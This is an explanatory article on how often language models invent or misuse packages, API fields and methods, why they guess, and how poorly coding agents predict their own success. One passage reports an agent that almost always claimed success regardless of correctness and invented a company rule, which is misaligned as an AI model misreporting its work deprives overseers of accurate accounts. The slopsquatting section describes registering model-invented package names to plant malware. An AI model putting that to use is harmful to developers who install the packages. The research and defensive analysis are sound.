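# How reliable language models are with software interfaces and at correcting their own mistakes

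## What an API call contains and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, and much of what people ask it to produce is code. Most of that code depends on other software. For example, a program that books a meeting or charges a card must send a request to another company's software in exactly the form that software accepts. An application programming interface, or API, is the published interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Language models often write these requests, some inside programs that a developer reads and runs later and some for immediate execution. A model sometimes writes a name that does not exist or uses an existing name incorrectly, and either mistake can look like a correct request. Researchers have tried to measure how often these mistakes happen, whether a model can find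 them afterwards, and how much a person still has to check.

### One request, part by part

One of the tasks that Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, set for language models is to create a new calendar in Google Calendar with the title "Example Calendar" and the time zone of Los Angeles. Without the program code around it, the correct request comes down to this:

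```
POST /calendar/v3/calendars

{
  "summary": "Example Calendar",
  "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"
}
```

The first line pairs a method of HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers share, with an address on Google's server. Such a pair is an endpoint, or one operation of a web API. According to Google's *calendar api*, a machine-readable description of the service, GET on the address of an existing calendar returns its details, while DELETE on the same address deletes the calendar.

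The braces contain two fields, or parameters, which are named slots with a required type and format. Google calls the title `summary`, which a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. Google's *Calendars*, the reference page for these fields, defines `timeZone` as a name from the IANA Time Zone Database, a public catalogue with entries such as Europe/Zurich. Google requires only `summary`, so a request without a time zone still counts as complete.

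A request can also contain fields in the address, in a query string after it or in the headers, and it may fail if a correctly named field is in the wrong place. Morgen's *Events* documents one such case, in a service that puts calendars from several providers behind one API. The parameter `seriesUpdateMode`, which sets how many occurrences of a repeating event a change affects, belongs in the query string. The service returns an error if the parameter is in the body.

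A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields exist and what values they may take. If a field accepts only values from a fixed list, that list is called an enumeration. For example, Google's enumeration of conference types for a calendar consists of `eventHangout`, `eventNamedHangout` and `hangoutsMeet`. The last refers to the video-call service Google Meet, for which Morgen uses `googleMeet`. A programmer therefore has to look up which value each API accepts.

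Few programmers write the raw request by hand. The code in the benchmark is JavaScript and begins by loading Axios, a package that sends HTTP requests. A package is reusable code, usually published in a public registry so that others can install it by name.

The request can also reach Google through a tool call, without anyone saving a program. The model writes the request in a set format, for example the tool name `create_calendar` with the two values, and a surrounding program, which developers call the harness, carries it out and returns the result to the model. A person has some chance to read code in a file before it runs, while a harness may send the request immediately.

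### Six ways to break it

Suppose the model loads a package called `gcal-quick-create` instead of Axios, and nobody has ever published a package by that name. The failure comes early, when the installer looks up the name in the registry, finds nothing and stops. If the developer skips the installation, the JavaScript program halts at the line that loads the package. In a compiled language such as Java, the program fails to compile. But anyone can register an unused name, and once somebody has, the installation succeeds, the tools report no error, and a stranger's code runs on the developer's machine.

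An invented endpoint gets further before it fails. `POST /calendar/v3/calendars/create` looks natural, and Morgen's address for creating events does end in `create`, but Google's address for creating a calendar does not. JavaScript treats the address as an ordinary string, so the mistake surfaces at the server, which by HTTP convention answers an unknown address with the code 404, "not found". Google's *Handle API errors* documents 404 for resources such as calendars and events, and advises programs to retry at growing intervals. Retrying makes sense for a calendar that may become available later, but a program that retried an invented endpoint would keep failing. In Google's own Java library, each endpoint is a method, so the compiler would report the error before the program sent any request.

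The third mistake is writing `time_zone` instead of `timeZone`. It is an easy mistake to make. In the code samples for this request in Google's *Calendars*, the Python version has `timeZone` and the Ruby version has `time_zone`, because the Ruby library follows Ruby's naming conventions and translates the name before sending the request. A reply to juhi.hakhu in *Specifying timezone when creating meeting via zoom api*, a thread on the developer forum of the video-call company Zoom, gives a third spelling, `timezone`. JavaScript accepts any field name in such a request, so the result depends on the server. Morgen's endpoints for creating and updating events reject unknown fields with the code 400, "bad request". A more lenient server would ignore the unknown field, create a calendar with the right title and a default time zone, and report success. Google's reference page for calendars doesn't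 specify which of these its own server does. The server does return the new calendar in its response, so a test could compare the time zone there with the one in the request.

If a request uses the right field but a badly formed value, such as "Pacific Time" where the API requires an IANA name, Google's documented response is also a 400 error. The error can include a reason, the location of the fault and a message in plain English, and Google tells developers to read the message and change the request rather than repeat it. Some other services are less strict. Morgen warns that if a timed event's `timeZone` is empty, Apple's iCloud rejects the event, but Microsoft 365 fills in a time zone, often Africa/Abidjan, so the event may be hours away from the time the user intended.

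A call can also be correct for a version of the API that no longer exists. Google's *Upgrade now to Calendar APIv3* (2014) reminded developers that the third version had been out since 2011 and that the endpoints of the first two would close on November 17. Two days after that date, adnanra... (2014), in *Issue 703 in google-gdata*, reported that a synchronisation program had suddenly stopped working. Its request to the old address for a user's own calendars had returned a 403 ("forbidden") error. The timing fits the shutdown, although the report does not name a cause. The error was misleading, and the report's title describes the problem as a failure to log in. In the three years before the shutdown, the same outdated call would have returned no error. Google's *Events*, the reference page for creating calendar entries, still lists the old parameter `sendNotifications`, marks it as superseded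 by `sendUpdates`, and warns that some emails may be sent even when its value is false.

The last mistake is a legal call that does the wrong thing. Google's API has a method, `patch`, that takes the same two fields and overwrites those of an existing calendar. If the model picks `patch`, the package, endpoint, field names and values are all legal and the server reports success, but the user has no new calendar and an old one has lost its title. Other methods are also easy to confuse. `calendarList.insert` only adds an existing calendar to the user's list, though its name suggests that it creates one. `calendars.clear` deletes every event on the account's primary calendar, whereas `calendars.delete` removes a secondary calendar. As Maninger and colleagues point out, static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, can show that a call is legal but not that it does the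 task. A test can show this if its author has specified the expected result, which here is one more calendar with the right title and time zone, and no change to the others. Without such a test, the mistake goes unnoticed unless the user finds it.

### Loud errors and silent failures

Some of these mistakes are loud errors, which stop the build, halt the program or return an error code that other software can act on. Others are silent failures, in which the response indicates success but does not answer the intended request. A loud error usually requires a second attempt but provides information that can guide it. After a silent failure, the next step builds on a wrong result, and whoever eventually notices the problem may find it far from the request that caused it.

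The same mistake can cause an error on one server and pass silently on another. `time_zone` is correct in Ruby, but Morgen's server rejects it with an error, and a server that discards unknown fields would ignore it. Google's *Events* documents one case of discarding in the same API. A program that creates an event can include the details of a video conference, but the server ignores them unless the request also sets `conferenceDataVersion` to 1, and the default is 0. A model that omits this parameter gets its event without the conference. Similarly, Morgen's colour setting for Google events has no effect on an Office 365 or iCloud calendar.

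Researchers sort mistakes by type as well as by whether they cause a visible error. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) examined by hand 6,701 wrong calls in Python and Java from StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the GPT-4 version of GitHub Copilot. They sorted the calls into four types: a valid call that does not suit the purpose, a method or parameter that does not exist, a missing item and a superfluous one. They also note that misuse need not cause an immediate failure. They largely set aside outdated calls, because even a human reviewer cannot tell from a short piece of code which version of a library the project uses. They call all four types "misuse", but it is more useful to separate API hallucination, where a package, function, endpoint or field does not exist, from API misuse, where something that does exist is used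 wrongly. Looking up a name can often catch a hallucination, but detecting misuse may require knowing what the user wanted.

### Where the names come from

A model writes an API request as it writes any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute the probability of every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. These probabilities reflect patterns in the training data. Both `timeZone` and `time_zone` are common in real code, so either ending can be probable after `time`. The text so far may make the right one more probable, but no step in this process checks the finished name against Google's list of fields.

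A model can copy the correct name if the documentation is in its context (the text it receives along with the task) or if it can look the name up through a tool. Maninger and colleagues withheld the documentation on purpose to find out how much the models had retained from training. They also did so because the specification of the workplace chat service Slack runs to about 126,000 tokens, more than most of the models they tested could take in. Such limits were already rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model they used to draft their tasks, had room for two million tokens.

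A similar difference separates two kinds of self-correction. In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer with no new information. If it wrote `time_zone` and is told to check its work, it can use only its training and the text already in its context. Correction with outside evidence gives the model new information, such as a compiler error, a test result, a registry lookup, or the calendar that Google's server returned with the wrong time zone. An experiment that feeds error messages back to the model therefore does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone.

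Outside evidence also varies in strength. To confirm a deletion, Morgen recommends checking for both a success code from the delete request and a 404 when the program then asks for the same event. The 404 alone would prove little, since an event that never existed produces the same code. Morgen also doesn't accept an event's absence from a list as proof, because the event may just fall outside the dates searched.

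### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can explain why a system that learns from examples will make certain errors, and sometimes it can prove that, under stated assumptions, the errors cannot fall below some level. But finding a particular model's error rate on Google Calendar requires a controlled test with fixed tasks and known answers, and the result holds for the models, tasks and instructions that the researchers used. Maninger and colleagues intercept each request before it leaves the machine and compare it with the correct one. Their method can establish that `time_zone` is wrong, but not what Google's server would have done with it.

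A live probe, which sends the faulty request to the real service and records the response, can settle that, but only for the sampled services on the day of the probe, since a company can change its server without notice. Case reports prove that a kind of failure happens in real use. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the requests that went well, and the cause often stays uncertain, as with the synchronisation program of 2014. Surveys reach many more developers and record what they have noticed and what they believe, but they miss the failures nobody noticed, which matter most when no person is checking.

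Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a system got right, not how likely it is to get the same task right every time it is run. Maninger and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token, which largely removes chance from the output, so their figures do not show how much the answers would vary under the more random settings common in everyday use. Anyone who plans to use a system without a person checking each output before it takes effect needs to know that variation as well as the average.

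## Why models guess, and whether their confidence can be trusted

A model without Google's documentation may not know the name of the time zone field in the calendar task. It could say so, but it may instead write `time_zone` and give no sign of doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to the way developers train and grade models. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the other works at Georgia Tech.

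In May 2025, for example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They define a hallucination as any plausible falsehood. This definition is broader than that of API hallucination because it includes false claims about things that exist.

The argument has one part for each stage of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to make it more useful and, among other things, to reduce its false statements.

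### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

In their analysis of pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which seems easier. In their hypothetical test of judgment, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are randomly selected plausible errors. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Its answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and as "error" otherwise.

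A model that does badly on this test must also write errors. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all the plausible errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. If it rejects valid statements instead, it gives them too little probability, and most of the missing probability has to go to errors. Each kind of statement makes up only half the test, so the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on the test. The exact bound is:

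```
writing error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − δ
```

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between two shares, the share of the training text and the share of the model's output made up of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If these shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of those statements by a constant would bring the model closer to its training text. Pretraining rewards that kind of improvement, so δ should be small by the end. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on whether it writes one token at a time.

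### Facts that appear only once

No model can reliably tell valid statements from errors when no pattern separates them. Birthdays have no such pattern, because a stranger's name doesn't make one date more likely than another. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

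It may seem odd to count the facts that appear once, when the trouble comes from those that never appear. But nobody can count what is missing from a sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it: the share of observations that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next observation will be something new. A base model answers these new questions about as readily as its training text answers questions of that kind, and nearly all of its answers are wrong. The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

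```
error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any of the questions, and N is the number of training examples. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/E is about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the training text. It also assumes that each question has a single right answer (besides "I don't know"), drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions, with only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are unrealistic, but argue that errors in the training text or several wordings for each fact would tend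 to raise a model's error rate.

Kalai and colleagues do not study APIs, so applying the theorem to rare field names is an inference. It seems most reasonable for names like `summary`, which Google could just as well have called `title`. But field names are not random. A model trained on many of Google's other names can learn to favor `timeZone` over `time_zone`, and may get right a name that never appeared in its training text. The bound is also weak when there are few alternatives. If a field has only four plausible wrong names, 2/E is 50 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless more than half the training examples are singletons. (A separate result by Kalai and colleagues covers short lists of choices, but it assumes that the model cannot abstain.) The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect more invented names for obscure APIs than for famous ones, but it can't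 supply an error rate for either.

Rare facts are only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, although no fact was missing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working first, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Errors in the training text are another source, probably including outdated API calls in old public code.

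The theorem also does not show that every finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could use a database of answers and a calculator for the questions they cover, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate explanation for why finished models still guess.

### How grading rewards a guess

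Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Suppose a model is 30% sure of a field name, and the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores 0, so the model does better by guessing, as it would with any chance of being right. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and succeeds if its code changes pass the unit tests. Developers who train and choose models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

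The result changes if wrong answers lose points. With a penalty of 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model scores higher by abstaining. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and k the penalty. A guess scores p − (1 − p) × k on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the examiner can set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which makes k/(1 + k) equal t.

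| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do the same and state in each question's instructions the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. They want this done in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, rather than in special tests for hallucination. With the threshold stated, a model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be, and the same model can do best at every threshold if it can tell answers that are 30% likely to be right from those that are 80% likely.

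### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 field names and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Here is an invented example with 100 field names:

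| Stated confidence | Names | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 25 = 19.5 percentage points, or 0.195. Because the model is overconfident in every group, the ECE also equals its average confidence (83.5%) minus its overall accuracy (64%).

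A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. If a model gets 64% of names right and reports 64% confidence in every one, its ECE is zero, but nobody could use the score to decide which names to look up. Researchers also measure discrimination, usually with the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

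A model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote, and it may be high even for a wrong name such as `time_zone`. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, so the model generates it in the same way as the answer. A user can also measure agreement between samples, without either number, by running the same request several times and comparing the answers. Three different birthdays for the same person are a clear sign of guessing, but a model may also give the same wrong field name every time.

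Early results were fairly encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure of whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that language models can. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration in programming.

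Code is harder to judge in this way than a multiple-choice answer, because one wrong token among hundreds can make a program fail. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe two programs for the same task with similar average token probabilities. The correct one compares every pair of elements in a list, while the other compares only neighbours and fails.

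Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 ways of scoring a finished program, including token probabilities, agreement among up to ten samples and ratings by a model acting as judge. The best score varied across combinations of model and benchmark, and its AUC ranged from 0.598 to 0.696. Recalibrating the scores against known results brought them closer to real probabilities, but the new scores were little more informative than the benchmark's overall pass rate. The study covers four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems. For this comparison, they left out BigCodeBench, the benchmark with the most calls to software libraries, because some of the models solved too few of its tasks.

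Scoring confidence separately for smaller pieces of code may make the scores more reliable. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that fine-grained scores had a lower calibration error than a single score for the whole output, based on tests of 14 models on three code revision tasks. Fine-grained scoring makes sense for API calls because a single score for the whole program could hide doubt about one field.

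### Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it read and edit files and run commands over many steps. Kaddour and colleagues asked whether such agents can predict their own success. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench in which the average repair changes 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate agents using the same models then estimated the probability of success. They could read the code but not run it or see test results.

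Some agents gave an estimate before work started, and others after reviewing the finished patch. A third group was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates, some of which come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before work | Estimate after review | Estimate after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
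| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the averages were far too high, and the ranking was poor, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The agents' best scores were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

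For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates from the ordinary review, although the reviewers had more information. With 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant, but one case shows how a finished patch might mislead a reviewer. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was having to know the exact key or enumeration value in Chromium, the underlying browser code, without a reference. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%. The patch failed, though Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether the enumeration value caused the failure.

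The bug hunt helped with another failed patch, this one for the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

On average, though, the instruction to find bugs seems to have affected the models differently. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. A statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the instruction to find bugs, but did not improve the ranking. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but the sample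 is too small to rule out chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when agents were 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a task. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An operator who stopped agents when they became less confident would therefore have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also report that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than random at ranking their chances of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except in the Claude family. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that agents' confidence exceeds their success rate with all three methods it compares. It recommends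 using the confidence scores to rank actions, but not as probabilities until they are recalibrated.

Results for later models are more mixed. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents estimated their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark whose tests they could not see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points and gave themselves high scores even on tasks they had failed. When asked for the estimate in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its score, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for runs that scored below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, and estimated 86% for runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Language models are therefore not always overconfident, and a correction that works for one model could make the next model's estimates less accurate.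 These agents estimated a test score rather than a probability of success, so the gaps are not directly comparable with those of Kaddour and colleagues.

Overconfidence is a particular problem when failures produce no error message. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent worked in business management software where bad imports and incorrect field names caused errors but violations of company policy did not. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to apply it.

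A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, may better indicate whether its output is correct than its stated confidence does. Rathnasuriya and Yang found systematic differences in activations between passing and failing programs that did not appear in the token probabilities, but they describe this analysis as exploratory. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a method that averages the activations from an agent's actions and trains a simple classifier to predict success from them. Such methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

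### Would different grading be enough?

Models may still guess when they have documentation or web search. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but argue that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. They also accept that their theory leaves out errors that depend on context missing from the request. For example, if a user asks for "a calendar" and means an existing one, creating a new one may be a mistake, but nothing in the request would show it.

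The claim about grading is harder to test, because benchmarks are only one of several influences on post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and says that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than earlier models. Most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining when that improvement came, so developers can evidently make some progress without changing how benchmarks are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes other pressures toward guessing. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models used as judges tend to favour long answers and miss subtle errors. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change these preferences.

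Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but that the estimates were too high. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance of success at 73% when its real chance was 35%. Suppose an agent with those averages gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so that it should answer only when its chance is above 50%. It follows this rule correctly and answers, expecting 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 points, but on average it scores 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30.

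Kalai and colleagues could reply that penalties would push developers to fix inflated confidence estimates, since a model with this problem would fall in the rankings. That is plausible, but the fix would have to come through training. Telling a model that it may abstain is a weaker measure, and in Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests it did not reliably lead small models to abstain on the programs they got wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes a more developed way to encourage abstention without changing the model.

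The right penalty also depends on the call. An invented field name that returns a 400 error requires only one more attempt, so guessing may be sensible, but a mistaken `calendars.clear` empties the user's primary calendar. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm but consider this impractical for a general benchmark. A developer who knows which calls are destructive could set a separate confidence threshold for each, but these thresholds depend on the model's estimates being accurate. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, 72% of the estimates for failed patches were at or above 70% after an ordinary review, compared with 45% after the bug hunt.

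## Tests of what models remember about packages, libraries and web APIs

Researchers test what a model remembers by asking it for code without giving it the documentation, then comparing the names in its answer with an official list. The list is a public registry for packages and usually the published documentation for library functions and web APIs. The researchers' definition of a mistake can change the result almost as much as the choice of model.

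### Invented packages

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), a study of 2024 models by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked whether the packages in the code existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different package names, and 81% of them appeared in the output of only one model each.

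In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same 39,969 questions in April 2026. About half the questions come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. The full set is split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each question once, and five answers were lost, leaving 199,840.

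A program collected package names from the install commands and import lines in these answers. In November 2026, Churilov, an independent researcher, looked the names up in PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript. A name counted as missing only if two different queries failed to find it on each of two consecutive days. A name still counted as invented if someone created the package after the model wrote the name.

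| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Answers refused or without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
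| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. An answer without code can't contain an invented package. Excluding those answers raises its rate per answer to about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the figures may not reflect what it can do with more reasoning.

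The large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared in this sample, but its only open model is DeepSeek V3.2. Smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. But size does not explain the ranking, since Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet.

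Models invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages they mentioned when answering Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% when answering the questions written by a model. Churilov suggests this is because the model-written questions are less like what the models saw in training. All the questions have been public since January 2025, so some of the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

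### How counting changes the rate

The first three versions of the paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% for the same experiment. The fourth version, which is the source of the figures above, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth because Churilov had found mistakes in the method used in the earlier versions to identify invented packages.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Most of the removed mentions, 189, were correct import names that the earlier versions had treated as packages that did not exist. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, a developer installs `scikit-learn` but writes `import sklearn`. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the older list used for checking. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept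 as a package name, and the remaining 12 were uncertain cases or spelling variants.

These corrections bring the rates for all five models below the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, which four of them exceeded under the earlier method. Churilov did not recalculate the 2024 figures in the same way, so it is hard to say whether commercial models have improved. The fall from the 2024 open-model average of 21.7% to DeepSeek's 4.80% is much too large for a correction of this size to explain.

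The program probably misses some invented packages, because it reads only the first package in a Python install command and ignores several other ways of installing packages. It probably also counts some correct code as wrong, because it recognises only about 1,157 import names that differ from their package names.

### Slopsquatting

If a model invents a package name, installing the package normally fails unless someone has registered that name. An attacker can ask models many programming questions, note which suggested packages do not exist, and upload malicious code under one of those names. Developers who get the same suggestion may then install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelled versions of popular package names.

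The attack is cheap because anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm for free. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model use for the whole experiment.

Names that several models invent are especially useful to an attacker. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names. Just over half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials and posts, which call a package by an informal name, and formed others by applying a naming convention too widely. Checking whether a package exists by asking a second model is therefore unreliable, because that model may have learned the same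 mistake.

An attacker can't register all of these names. Four of the JavaScript names are in a namespace that belongs to an organisation, so outsiders can't use them, and PyPI blocks some names. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the list and said that 41 of the Python names were open to registration. The security company Socket found 12 JavaScript names that were open to registration.

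The earlier list was online by mistake from the end of April until November 2026, so Churilov could check whether publishing it had attracted registrations. Someone had registered 1 of the 104 names that all five models invented (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names (1.1%). This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe, because the comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% unless it reached about 10%.

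At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. For 13 of these, npm had replaced the malicious package with a harmless placeholder, so a simple lookup would show that the package exists. A lookup can therefore catch an invented name that nobody has registered, but it can't show that a registered package is safe or is the one the developer needs.

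### Functions in well-known libraries

Even when a model picks the right package, it still has to remember the functions inside it. Wu, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with Java's standard library in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*. Java calls its functions methods and groups them into classes. For each of 2,397 classes, the researchers asked a model to list up to five useful methods with their parameters and return types, repeating each request ten times. They marked a method as correct only if every part matched the Java 8 documentation.

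The models were gpt-3.5-turbo, which Wu and colleagues call ChatGPT, and two open coding models with about 7 billion parameters. Between 58% and 84% of the recommended methods were wrong. The table converts the breakdown of errors into shares of all the recommended methods.

| Model | Wrong in any way | Method name does not exist | Wrong parameters or return type | Not a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
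| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 58% | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 83% | 68% | 7% | 8% |
| MagiCoder | 84% | 65% | 6% | 13% |

These rates are more than ten times those for packages, but the models were older and the test was much stricter, since a method could fail because of one parameter type. Wu and colleagues also examined 384 of ChatGPT's errors by hand and classed only 51% as invented names. Another 32% were failures to follow the instructions, such as leaving out a return type. By this hand count, ChatGPT invented about 30% of the methods it recommended, rather than the 45% in the table.

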